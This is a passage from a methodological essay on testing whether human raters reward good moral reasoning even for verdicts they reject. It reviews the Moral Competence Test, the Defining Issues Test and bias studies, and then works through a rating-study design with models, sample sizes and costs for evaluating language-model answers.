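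Lind says the test avoids imposing an outside standard because it scores participants by their own moral orientations. This is partly right, since the formula uses Kohlberg's six categories but not his order. A rater who gives Stage 1 arguments the highest scores and Stage 6 arguments the lowest, on both sides, therefore also has a C-score of 100, as does one who gives +4 to every appeal to the good of society and −4 to everything else. Both raters are consistent, but calling them competent graders of moral reasoning requires a separate argument about which reasons are better.

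A researcher who uses Kohlberg's stage order to check whether scores rise with quality is assuming that later stages are better. If they are not, a rater could lose marks for good judgment.

As evidence for the test, Lind reports that experts in Kohlberg's stages reviewed the arguments and that, across many studies, people have preferred the stages almost unanimously in the order Kohlberg predicted. Six stages can be ordered in 720 ways, so Lind puts the probability of a chance match at 1 in 720. This rules out random preferences but doesn't show that the order matches the arguments' quality. People may prefer appeals to justice over appeals to revenge because justice sounds nobler.

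Lind also cites studies linking C-scores to helping people in distress, keeping contracts and reporting wrongdoing. He considers a score of about 20 critical because, in experiments, moral principles have little influence on the behaviour of people who score below it. That threshold is slightly below the average score from random clicking, so applying it to individual raters would be unwise.

A more independent check produced mixed results. According to *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, a guide for ethics teachers, Biggs and Colesante (2015) gave the test to two US samples totaling 772 people. The results met Lind's criteria for the test. But after the researchers controlled for which stages people preferred, those with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic. This may be because dogmatic people apply the same rule to every argument, whichever side it supports, and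 that consistency raises their C-scores.

### The Defining Issues Test and politics

The Defining Issues Test, another test based on Kohlberg's stages, shows what can go wrong when a standard of moral reasoning overlaps with political opinion. People taking the test, which the psychologist James Rest developed, read five or six dilemmas, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family, then rate and rank short statements of what matters most in deciding. The original score, the P score, is the share of their choices that appeal to Stages 5 and 6. A newer score, N2, also reflects how much lower they rate statements about personal interests than statements that appeal to Stages 5 and 6.

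This measure doesn't compare arguments for and against a person's verdict, so it doesn't test how people grade arguments for the side they reject. Someone can score high by choosing principled considerations that all support the conclusion she already held.

Kunka describes a long dispute over what the higher stages represent. Studies had repeatedly found that conservatives favour Stage 4 reasoning, which emphasises law and social order, while liberals favour Stages 5 and 6. Kohlberg and Rest thought that political attitudes partly reflected how far people's reasoning had developed. The psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler replied that Stages 4 and 5 are rival political outlooks, and that Kohlberg had ranked his own liberal values highest.

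In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone asked students to take the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as someone of a different political outlook. Right-wing and moderate students got higher P scores when they answered as a left-wing radical. If these students had been unable to understand the higher-stage statements, they should have found it hard to pick them out. It seems more likely that they understood the statements but gave other considerations more weight when answering as themselves.

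They might also have chosen whatever sounded radical. The test partly guards against this by including lofty but meaningless statements to catch people trying to fake a high score. Researchers could add a similar item to a rejected-side test, such as an impressive-sounding argument for silence that gives no reason. This item would be a harder test than an absurd argument, since participants in Landes and colleagues' study followed advice that gave no reasons but resisted advice that gave absurd ones.

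Rest's side had some evidence that ability matters. Kunka describes a study in which Rest tested whether people understood arguments from each stage. Only one of the 16 people who never reasoned above Stage 4 understood arguments from higher stages. But the scoring system Rest used was later revised in a way that lowered people's stages, and Kunka suspects the criteria for understanding may have favoured people who accepted the principles.

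Kohlberg's stages may describe a real pattern without ranking reasons by quality. *Stages of moral judgment development* applied a statistical model to 55,319 completed tests and found that the order of the stages in the data fitted Kohlberg's well. But Kunka points out that even if people reach Stage 5 after Stage 4, showing that Stage 5 is a better way to reason takes a separate argument.

The test's defenders acknowledge that its scores correlate with political attitudes. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* gives typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.65, but also reports that scores predict outcomes such as education and professional decisions better than political attitudes alone do. So the test probably measures something besides politics, but a researcher can't tell how much of one person's score reflects politics.

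According to the page, political scientists and philosophers scored highest, and Rest used them to set the top of the scale. These experts mostly agreed about what the characters in the dilemmas should do. Like the experts behind the Argument Evaluation Test, they may have brought their shared verdicts into the standard.

Lind's test is less open to this kind of role-play. Lind reports that instructions like those in Emler's study didn't raise participants' C-scores. Part of the reason is how the score is calculated. If the third rater in the earlier table answers as someone who favours silence, she will add 1.5 to her ratings of the arguments for silence and subtract 1.5 from the others. The effect of side reverses but explains the same amount of variance, so her C-score stays at 56. To raise it, she would have to favour her adopted side less or respond more strongly to the arguments' stage.

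### Arguments about the Iraq war

Test arguments are usually short and artificial. LaLlave (2006), in *Moral Judgment Competence and Attitude as Moderators of Decisions Concerning War*, applied Lind's design to a dispute that participants already knew well. The arguments were passages from political speeches made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, six by George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who supported the war, and six by Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, who opposed it.

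In 2004, 397 people said how far they agreed that the war was necessary and how far they accepted each argument. They also said whether each argument seemed realistic or illusory and whether it evoked constructive or destructive feelings. LaLlave had scored the arguments by stage in advance. The set covered only Stages 3 to 6 because political speeches that used Stage 1 or 2 reasoning were hard to find.

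LaLlave concludes that people's attitude to the war and their capacity to rely on moral principles both affected which arguments they accepted. This fits Lind's view that opinion and sensitivity to moral reasons both influence a rating, and shows that Lind's design can be adapted to real arguments.

But the sample was mostly German students, and 87.7% of all participants thought the war unnecessary. Only 8.1%, or about 32 people, thought it necessary. The study therefore has little data on how supporters of the war graded arguments against it.

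LaLlave's framework also wasn't neutral between the two verdicts. It associates arguments for the war with a lower moral principle and arguments against it with a higher one, and predicts that people will accept the arguments against it more readily. If they did, we couldn't tell whether they were recognising better reasoning or shared the framework's bias towards peace. The stage scores were meant to make the two sides comparable, but speeches also differ in tone and factual claims, and participants might have recognised some of the speakers' words.

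### Whether instructions help

Lord, Lepper and Preston returned to the capital punishment studies in 1984 to test whether instructions could make people grade both sides fairly. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this made no significant difference. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants did not rate studies that supported their view more highly than studies that opposed it.

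The second instruction probably worked because it gave people a specific check to perform. People who want to be fair may believe they already are, and so correct nothing. If they have to imagine the opposite result, they may notice that they would have forgiven a flaw they just criticised.

The instruction asks people to swap the verdict in their heads. With X, that is as hard as swapping it on paper. For Lena's case, a researcher could instead ask raters to think of an equally strong argument for the other verdict and consider whether they would give it the same score. Raters would have to judge what counts as equally strong, so this version may work less well. The 1984 result would need to be tested on moral answers before anyone could assume it applies to them.

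The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have argued that more intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when told to do so. Logic puzzles usually come with instructions to assume the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. With those instructions, more intelligent people are less influenced by whether they believe the conclusion. In studies where people graded arguments about abortion without such instructions, more intelligent participants favoured their own side as much as others did.

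Stanovich and his co-authors think that intelligence helps people put their beliefs aside once they know they should. But the puzzles also differ from arguments about abortion in having a definite answer. A direct test would have everyone grade the same arguments and tell a random half to put their beliefs aside. Most participants were university students, so the studies may have missed a relationship that would appear in a more varied group.

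In Deans-Browne and colleagues' replication, a general instruction to judge the evidence didn't remove the effect of belief. The best choice is therefore a specific instruction with a worked example from an unrelated case, along with a check of whether it reduces the agreement effect. An instruction that only made raters harsher would lower scores on both sides without making them fairer.

### Choosing raters by score

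A researcher could use rejected-side scores to exclude poor graders or give their ratings less weight. Lind opposes using his own test this way. He says it suits research and the evaluation of teaching methods, but not the evaluation of people, and that tests stop working within a few years when people have something to gain from a high score. Paid raters would have a reason to share the answers.

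A cut-off could also exclude some groups more than others. *What, If Anything, Most Memorable Personal Moral Dilemmas Can Tell Us* (Klimenko, 2021) studied 339 psychology students in Florida, 274 of them women. The men's C-scores averaged 17.9 and the women's 13.9. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 20 would admit about 43% of the men and 28% of the women. The gap may not be reliable, because there were few men and the gap was no longer significant when the analysis included the kind of personal dilemma each student remembered. But both averages are below the 22 expected from random clicking, so the cut-off would exclude most of these students while admitting about half of random clickers.

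A cut-off based on Defining Issues Test scores would mainly exclude conservatives. Suppose a panel is evenly split between liberals and conservatives, and the researcher keeps the half with the highest scores. If scores and political attitudes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 between them would make the new panel 63% liberal, and one of 0.65 would make it 73% liberal. On a question that divides liberals from conservatives, an agreement effect of 1 point would then give the liberal answer a lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points, although the original panel would have shown a tie.

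Even a politically neutral test can change the balance of verdicts. In the panel where 80 people want Lena to tell and 20 want her to keep quiet, suppose half of the first group and four fifths of the second pass. The new panel splits 40 to 16, so the majority falls from 80% to 71%. With a 1-point agreement effect, X's lead from agreement falls from 0.6 to 0.43 without anyone changing a score. Choosing a fixed number of the best graders from each side prevents this.

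Scoring an individual rater also takes more arguments than most tests provide. If a rater's scores really rise by half a point per level across six levels of quality, but also vary by about 1.5 points for other reasons, then a test with one argument for the rejected side at each level could estimate the rise as anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2. With four at each level, the range narrows to about 0.15 to 0.85. That is enough to identify someone who can't grade the other side at all, but not to rank two reasonably good graders.

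People who know what a good moral answer looks like should write the arguments, and the quality of the arguments shouldn't depend on Kohlberg's stages. The test of *MoReBench*'s criteria showed that producing such material is feasible. Writers from both sides of Lena's dilemma should check that the strong arguments for silence are as good as the strong arguments for telling.

Some people would fail a selection test because of their convictions. A rater who gives the lowest score to every argument for driving an unpopular family out of town would look incapable of grading the side she rejects, but she may think that no argument for that verdict deserves credit. Excluding her would leave a panel of people comfortable awarding points for such arguments, who may be worse judges of moral reasoning than she is. The test should therefore use cases on which thoughtful people disagree, where refusing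 to give any credit to the other side is harder to defend.

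## A combined design worked through with numbers

A researcher can combine most of these designs in one study to test whether a panel's ratings track the quality of moral reasoning, both among raters who reject the verdict and among those who share it.

### The protocol

1. In the first session, raters read a long list of dilemmas with no answers and record a verdict and a confidence rating for each.
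2. The researcher uses these verdicts to fill quotas, so that half of each answer's raters accept its verdict and half reject it. She analyses people near the midpoint of the slider separately.
3. About a week later, each rater reads one answer to each dilemma assigned to her. The researcher has prepared four answers per dilemma (two for each verdict, one with stronger reasoning and one with weaker) and picks one at random within the quotas.
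4. The rater grades the reasoning with the verdict removed and locks in the score.
5. The verdict appears, and she grades the reasoning again.
6. She gives her own verdict a second time.

Each rater sees only one answer per dilemma, as in swapping, so that they can't spot what the researcher changed. To measure drift, she asks each rater again about a few dilemmas from the first session that the rater never graded.

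### Writing the four answers

The stronger answer in favor of telling might say that Lena's friend is about to marry on the basis of a false belief, that Lena could have misread what she saw and should check first, and that the friend can still go ahead with the wedding once she knows. The weaker answer could leave out the possibility that Lena is mistaken and add that the two women have known each other for nine years. Raters must see the sentences that differ before they see the verdict, or the first score can't reflect the difference.

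Readers in the closest existing study reported some types of flaw more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had a model write sound reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, and then planted flaws in most of it. They attached both possible verdicts to each scenario, and 800 people each judged one text. Readers reported an error in 69% of texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. A study whose weaker answers only leave things out might therefore find a small quality effect even with attentive raters.

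Readers reported an error less often when the text sounded confident (40.5%) than when it sounded neutral (47%), so the stronger and weaker answers should sound equally confident and be about equally long.

In the same study, trust in the system correlated at 0.82 with agreement with its verdict. But Park and colleagues asked about agreement only after people had read the text and looked for errors. Among readers of flawed texts, those who reported an error agreed with the verdict less (3.30 on a seven-point scale) than those who didn't (4.08). Without readers' own verdicts from before they read the text, we can't tell how much of that gap already existed. Each scenario also had only one version of the reasoning, sound or flawed, so comparing sound with flawed reasoning meant comparing different scenarios.

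Before the main study, judges who favour telling and judges who favour silence compare the stronger and weaker answers for each verdict, and the researcher keeps a pair only if both groups rank it as intended. This is easier than matching arguments across verdicts, because she doesn't have to show that the best argument for telling is as strong as the best argument for silence. But the check removes pairs whose difference judges who oppose the verdict can't see, so the study may overestimate how well opponents grade ordinary answers.

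### The model and its coefficients

The researcher fits this model to the scores:

rating = *a* + *b* × strong + *c* × agrees + *d* × strong × agrees + rater + dilemma + noise

"Strong" is 1 for a stronger answer and 0 for a weaker one. "Agrees" is 1 if the rater's first-session verdict matches the answer's and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose these are the average scores after the verdict appears:

| | Weaker answer | Stronger answer |
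|---|---|---|
| Raters who reject the verdict | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Raters who share the verdict | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The four coefficients follow from the four averages.

- *a* is 2.8, the score that opponents give a weaker answer.
- *b* is 0.8, the extra that opponents give for stronger reasoning. An agreement effect can't produce this number, because none of these raters share the verdict.
- *c* is 1.0, the agreement effect on weaker answers.
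- *d* is 0.4, the interaction. Stronger reasoning gains 1.2 points among people who share the verdict, which is 0.4 more than it gains among opponents. Equivalently, the agreement effect is 1.4 points for stronger answers and 1.0 for weaker ones.

The rater term accounts for habits such as never giving a 7, and the dilemma term accounts for dilemmas that get higher ratings whatever the answer. The researcher builds the difference in quality into the texts, whereas Stanovich and West used experts' ratings to measure quality.

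She fits the model separately to the scores given before and after the verdict appears. For the earlier scores, *c* should be close to zero. If it is 0.5, raters are probably inferring the verdict from the reasoning.

### Why unequal agreement effects no longer matter

With only X and Y, the researcher had to make an assumption about how the agreement effect divided between the two groups. Including two levels of quality for each verdict removes the need for that assumption. Suppose people who favour telling add 0.5 points to answers they agree with, and people who favour silence add 1.5.

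| Answer | True quality | Raters who favour telling | Raters who favour silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, "tell her" | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Weaker, "tell her" | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Stronger, "don't tell her" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Weaker, "don't tell her" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

For each verdict, both groups rate the stronger answer 1.5 points above the weaker one. This is the true difference, because the bonuses cancel between answers with the same verdict. In the model, *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 1.0, the average of the two bonuses.

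The bonuses don't cancel when the researcher compares verdicts. The stronger answer for telling is really half a point better than the stronger one for silence, but one group rates it 1 point higher and the other rates it 1 point lower, so weighting the groups equally gives a tie. The combined design shows whether raters notice good reasoning on both sides of Lena's dilemma, but not which side has the better argument.

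### How many ratings it takes

The hardest number to estimate precisely is *b*, because it depends only on raters who disagree. Suppose the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and all ratings are independent. With *n* ratings at each quality level, the standard error of the difference is

1.5 × √(2/*n*)

For a standard error of 0.1, which gives a margin of about 0.2 points either way, *n* must be 450. The researcher needs 450 ratings by opponents of stronger answers and 450 of weaker ones.

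If only 20% of the panel rejects the verdict, as with "tell her" in the 80 to 20 panel, she has to collect 2,250 ratings of each answer to get 450 from opponents. That makes 4,500 ratings for the pair, 3,600 of them from people who agree with the verdict. If she uses a quota to reserve half the places for opponents, she needs only 1,800 ratings for the pair.

Pooling the two verdicts doesn't remove the need for quotas. If "tell her" and "don't tell her" get equal numbers of ratings, half of all ratings come from raters who disagree with the verdict they are rating, however the panel splits. But four fifths of those ratings would come from the majority reading arguments for silence, so they would mostly reflect people with the popular view.

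The assumption of independence is optimistic, since one person gives many ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings of social media comments to find how many are needed to tell a simulated model from a slightly worse one. When they ignored that the same people had rated whole batches of comments, 500 ratings were enough on seven of their eight measures. When they accounted for it, four of those seven measures needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000.

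Pandita and colleagues tried only a few sample sizes, so the fivefold increase is approximate, and their task was to match people's labels, not to grade arguments. The increase should be smaller here because each rater grades stronger answers to some dilemmas and weaker answers to others. A harsh rater lowers the scores of both, so her harshness largely cancels when they are compared. Raters also differ in how much they reward good reasoning. That difference doesn't cancel, but it adds little error with a few hundred raters.

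### Dilemmas are a sample too

Ten thousand ratings of the four answers about Lena would measure the quality effect for those answers very precisely. They would provide little evidence about moral reasoning in general, because the stronger answer might score higher only because of one good sentence.

Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that a study with one example of each category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. They describe research on whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. Some studies found that they did, some found the reverse and others found no difference, but most had used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them,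 so the earlier results could have depended on which child and which adult a study used.

Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when a study has few items, its chance of detecting a real effect levels off below 100%, sometimes far below, as the number of participants grows. They also warn that ignoring variation between items in the analysis produces too many false positives. In one field they cite, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

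A simplified form of their formula shows how this affects *b*:

(standard error)² = 4 × noise² / ratings + spread² / dilemmas

"Ratings" counts opponents' ratings at both quality levels together. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the true quality effect from one dilemma to another. If the spread is 0.6 points, an invented but plausible figure, the standard errors are:

| Dilemmas | With 900 opponents' ratings | With unlimited ratings |
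|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

If the 900 ratings come from four dilemmas, their standard error is 0.32, not the 0.1 it seemed to be. With four dilemmas, no number of raters would bring it below 0.30. With 72 dilemmas and 1,800 ratings from opponents, it falls to 0.1.

Dilemmas should be treated as random effects, even though nobody can draw them at random from a list of all possible ones. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that a random effect for items reflects only that the researcher could have chosen other items.

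Simonsohn (2025), however, argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten items can be more than enough if the researcher chooses them to rule out rival explanations, and that consistency across items matters more than the average. He reanalysed a study with 20 pairs of stories, which found that people think it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was intentional. Only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose to cope with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to get him help, which is a different reason for revealing a secret.

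A few well-chosen dilemmas would be enough to show that raters can reward good reasoning for a verdict they reject. Showing that they usually do so across the hundreds of dilemmas in a benchmark like *MoReBench* would take a larger and more varied set. In either case the researcher should plot the quality effect for every dilemma, as Simonsohn recommends, because an average of 0.8 could come from an effect of about 0.8 on every dilemma or from a mixture of zeros and twos. Anyone who repeats the study should write new dilemmas, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* advises for experiments of this kind.

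### The full bill

The study needs 3,600 pairs of scores, 1,800 from raters who reject the verdict and 1,800 from raters who share it. If each person grades 16 answers, that takes 225 people.

The quotas are easier to fill than they look, because nearly everyone holds a minority view about something. Suppose each person records verdicts on 40 of the 72 dilemmas and is in a 20% minority on eight of them. Each person then grades answers to those eight and to eight on which they agree with the majority. On average, 125 people record a verdict on each dilemma and 25 of them hold the minority view. That is just enough to fill the quota, so the researcher should recruit extra people to cover dropouts.

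If the two sessions take 90 minutes in total and raters earn $15 an hour, the top of the range Park and colleagues paid, the ratings cost about $5,100 before fees. The 288 answers will probably cost more, since someone has to write them and judges from both sides have to compare 144 pairs.

### Reading three possible results

Suppose stronger answers score about a point higher than weaker ones in both groups, before and after the verdict appears. The researcher can then say that, on dilemmas like these, the panel's ratings respond to the kinds of difference she built into the answers, even among people who reject the conclusion. If two language models give the same verdict and one scores higher, better reasoning is a credible explanation, though style could be another. She can't use the ratings to decide between X and Y, because *c* may still be large.

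Raters might also reward better reasoning only when they agree with the verdict. Suppose those who agree rate a better-reasoned answer one point higher, while those who disagree don't change their rating. If 80% of the panel favors telling and 20% favors silence, improving the case for telling would raise its average rating by 0.8 points, while the same improvement to the case for silence would raise its average by 0.2. A model that often gives unpopular verdicts would therefore get little credit for reasoning better. The researcher could still rank answers with the same verdict by using only the ratings of people who share it.

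She should base this reading on *d*, not on *b* being significant in one group but not the other. Effects of 0.25 and 0.15 with standard errors of 0.1 fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To find out whether opponents missed the better reasoning or refused to reward it, she can look at the scores given before the verdict appeared, if few raters had guessed it.

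In the third case, the quality effect nearly disappears when the verdict is revealed. Opponents rate the weaker answers 3.2 and the stronger ones 4.2 before they see the verdict, then 2.9 and 3.0 afterward. They can tell the answers apart, but learning the verdict changes how they score them. For this panel, the researcher should rely on the first scores and distrust opponents' ratings of complete answers.

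She should rule out two other explanations first. If the later scores were 1.1 and 1.2, the gap might have closed because opponents had almost no room to score lower. Or the gap may close because the "stronger" reasons support their verdict poorly, which raters couldn't see while the verdict was masked. In that case, it should also close among people who share the verdict.

A gap that remains after the reveal is weaker evidence than one that disappears. Raters who have locked in a 4 may stay near it to be consistent, so their second scores may depend more on quality than ratings of complete answers normally do. Giving a random quarter of the raters the complete answer from the start would test this, but would leave fewer ratings from before the reveal.

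### A cheaper version

With a smaller budget, the researcher could use 12 dilemmas that split people roughly evenly in a quick poll, which makes quotas unnecessary. In a single session, 100 people record their verdicts on all 12, do an unrelated task, and then grade one complete answer to each dilemma. Paying them $15 an hour for 45 minutes each costs about $1,100 in total. The researcher also needs only 48 answers instead of 288.

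This gives 1,200 ratings, about half of them from opponents. With the same spread between dilemmas, the standard error of *b* is about 0.21. A true quality effect of 1 point would show up clearly, give or take roughly half a point, but an effect of 0.3 points or a modest difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed.

The design collects no score before the reveal, so the researcher can't tell whether opponents who ignore quality would have noticed it in a masked answer. Raters will also remember the verdicts they gave half an hour earlier. Nobody gives a second verdict, so she can't measure persuasion. Dilemmas that split people evenly may differ from those on which most people agree, so the result may not apply to unpopular verdicts.

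She shouldn't save money by dropping the weaker answers. That would halve the writing, but with only one answer per verdict she would again have two equations and three unknowns.
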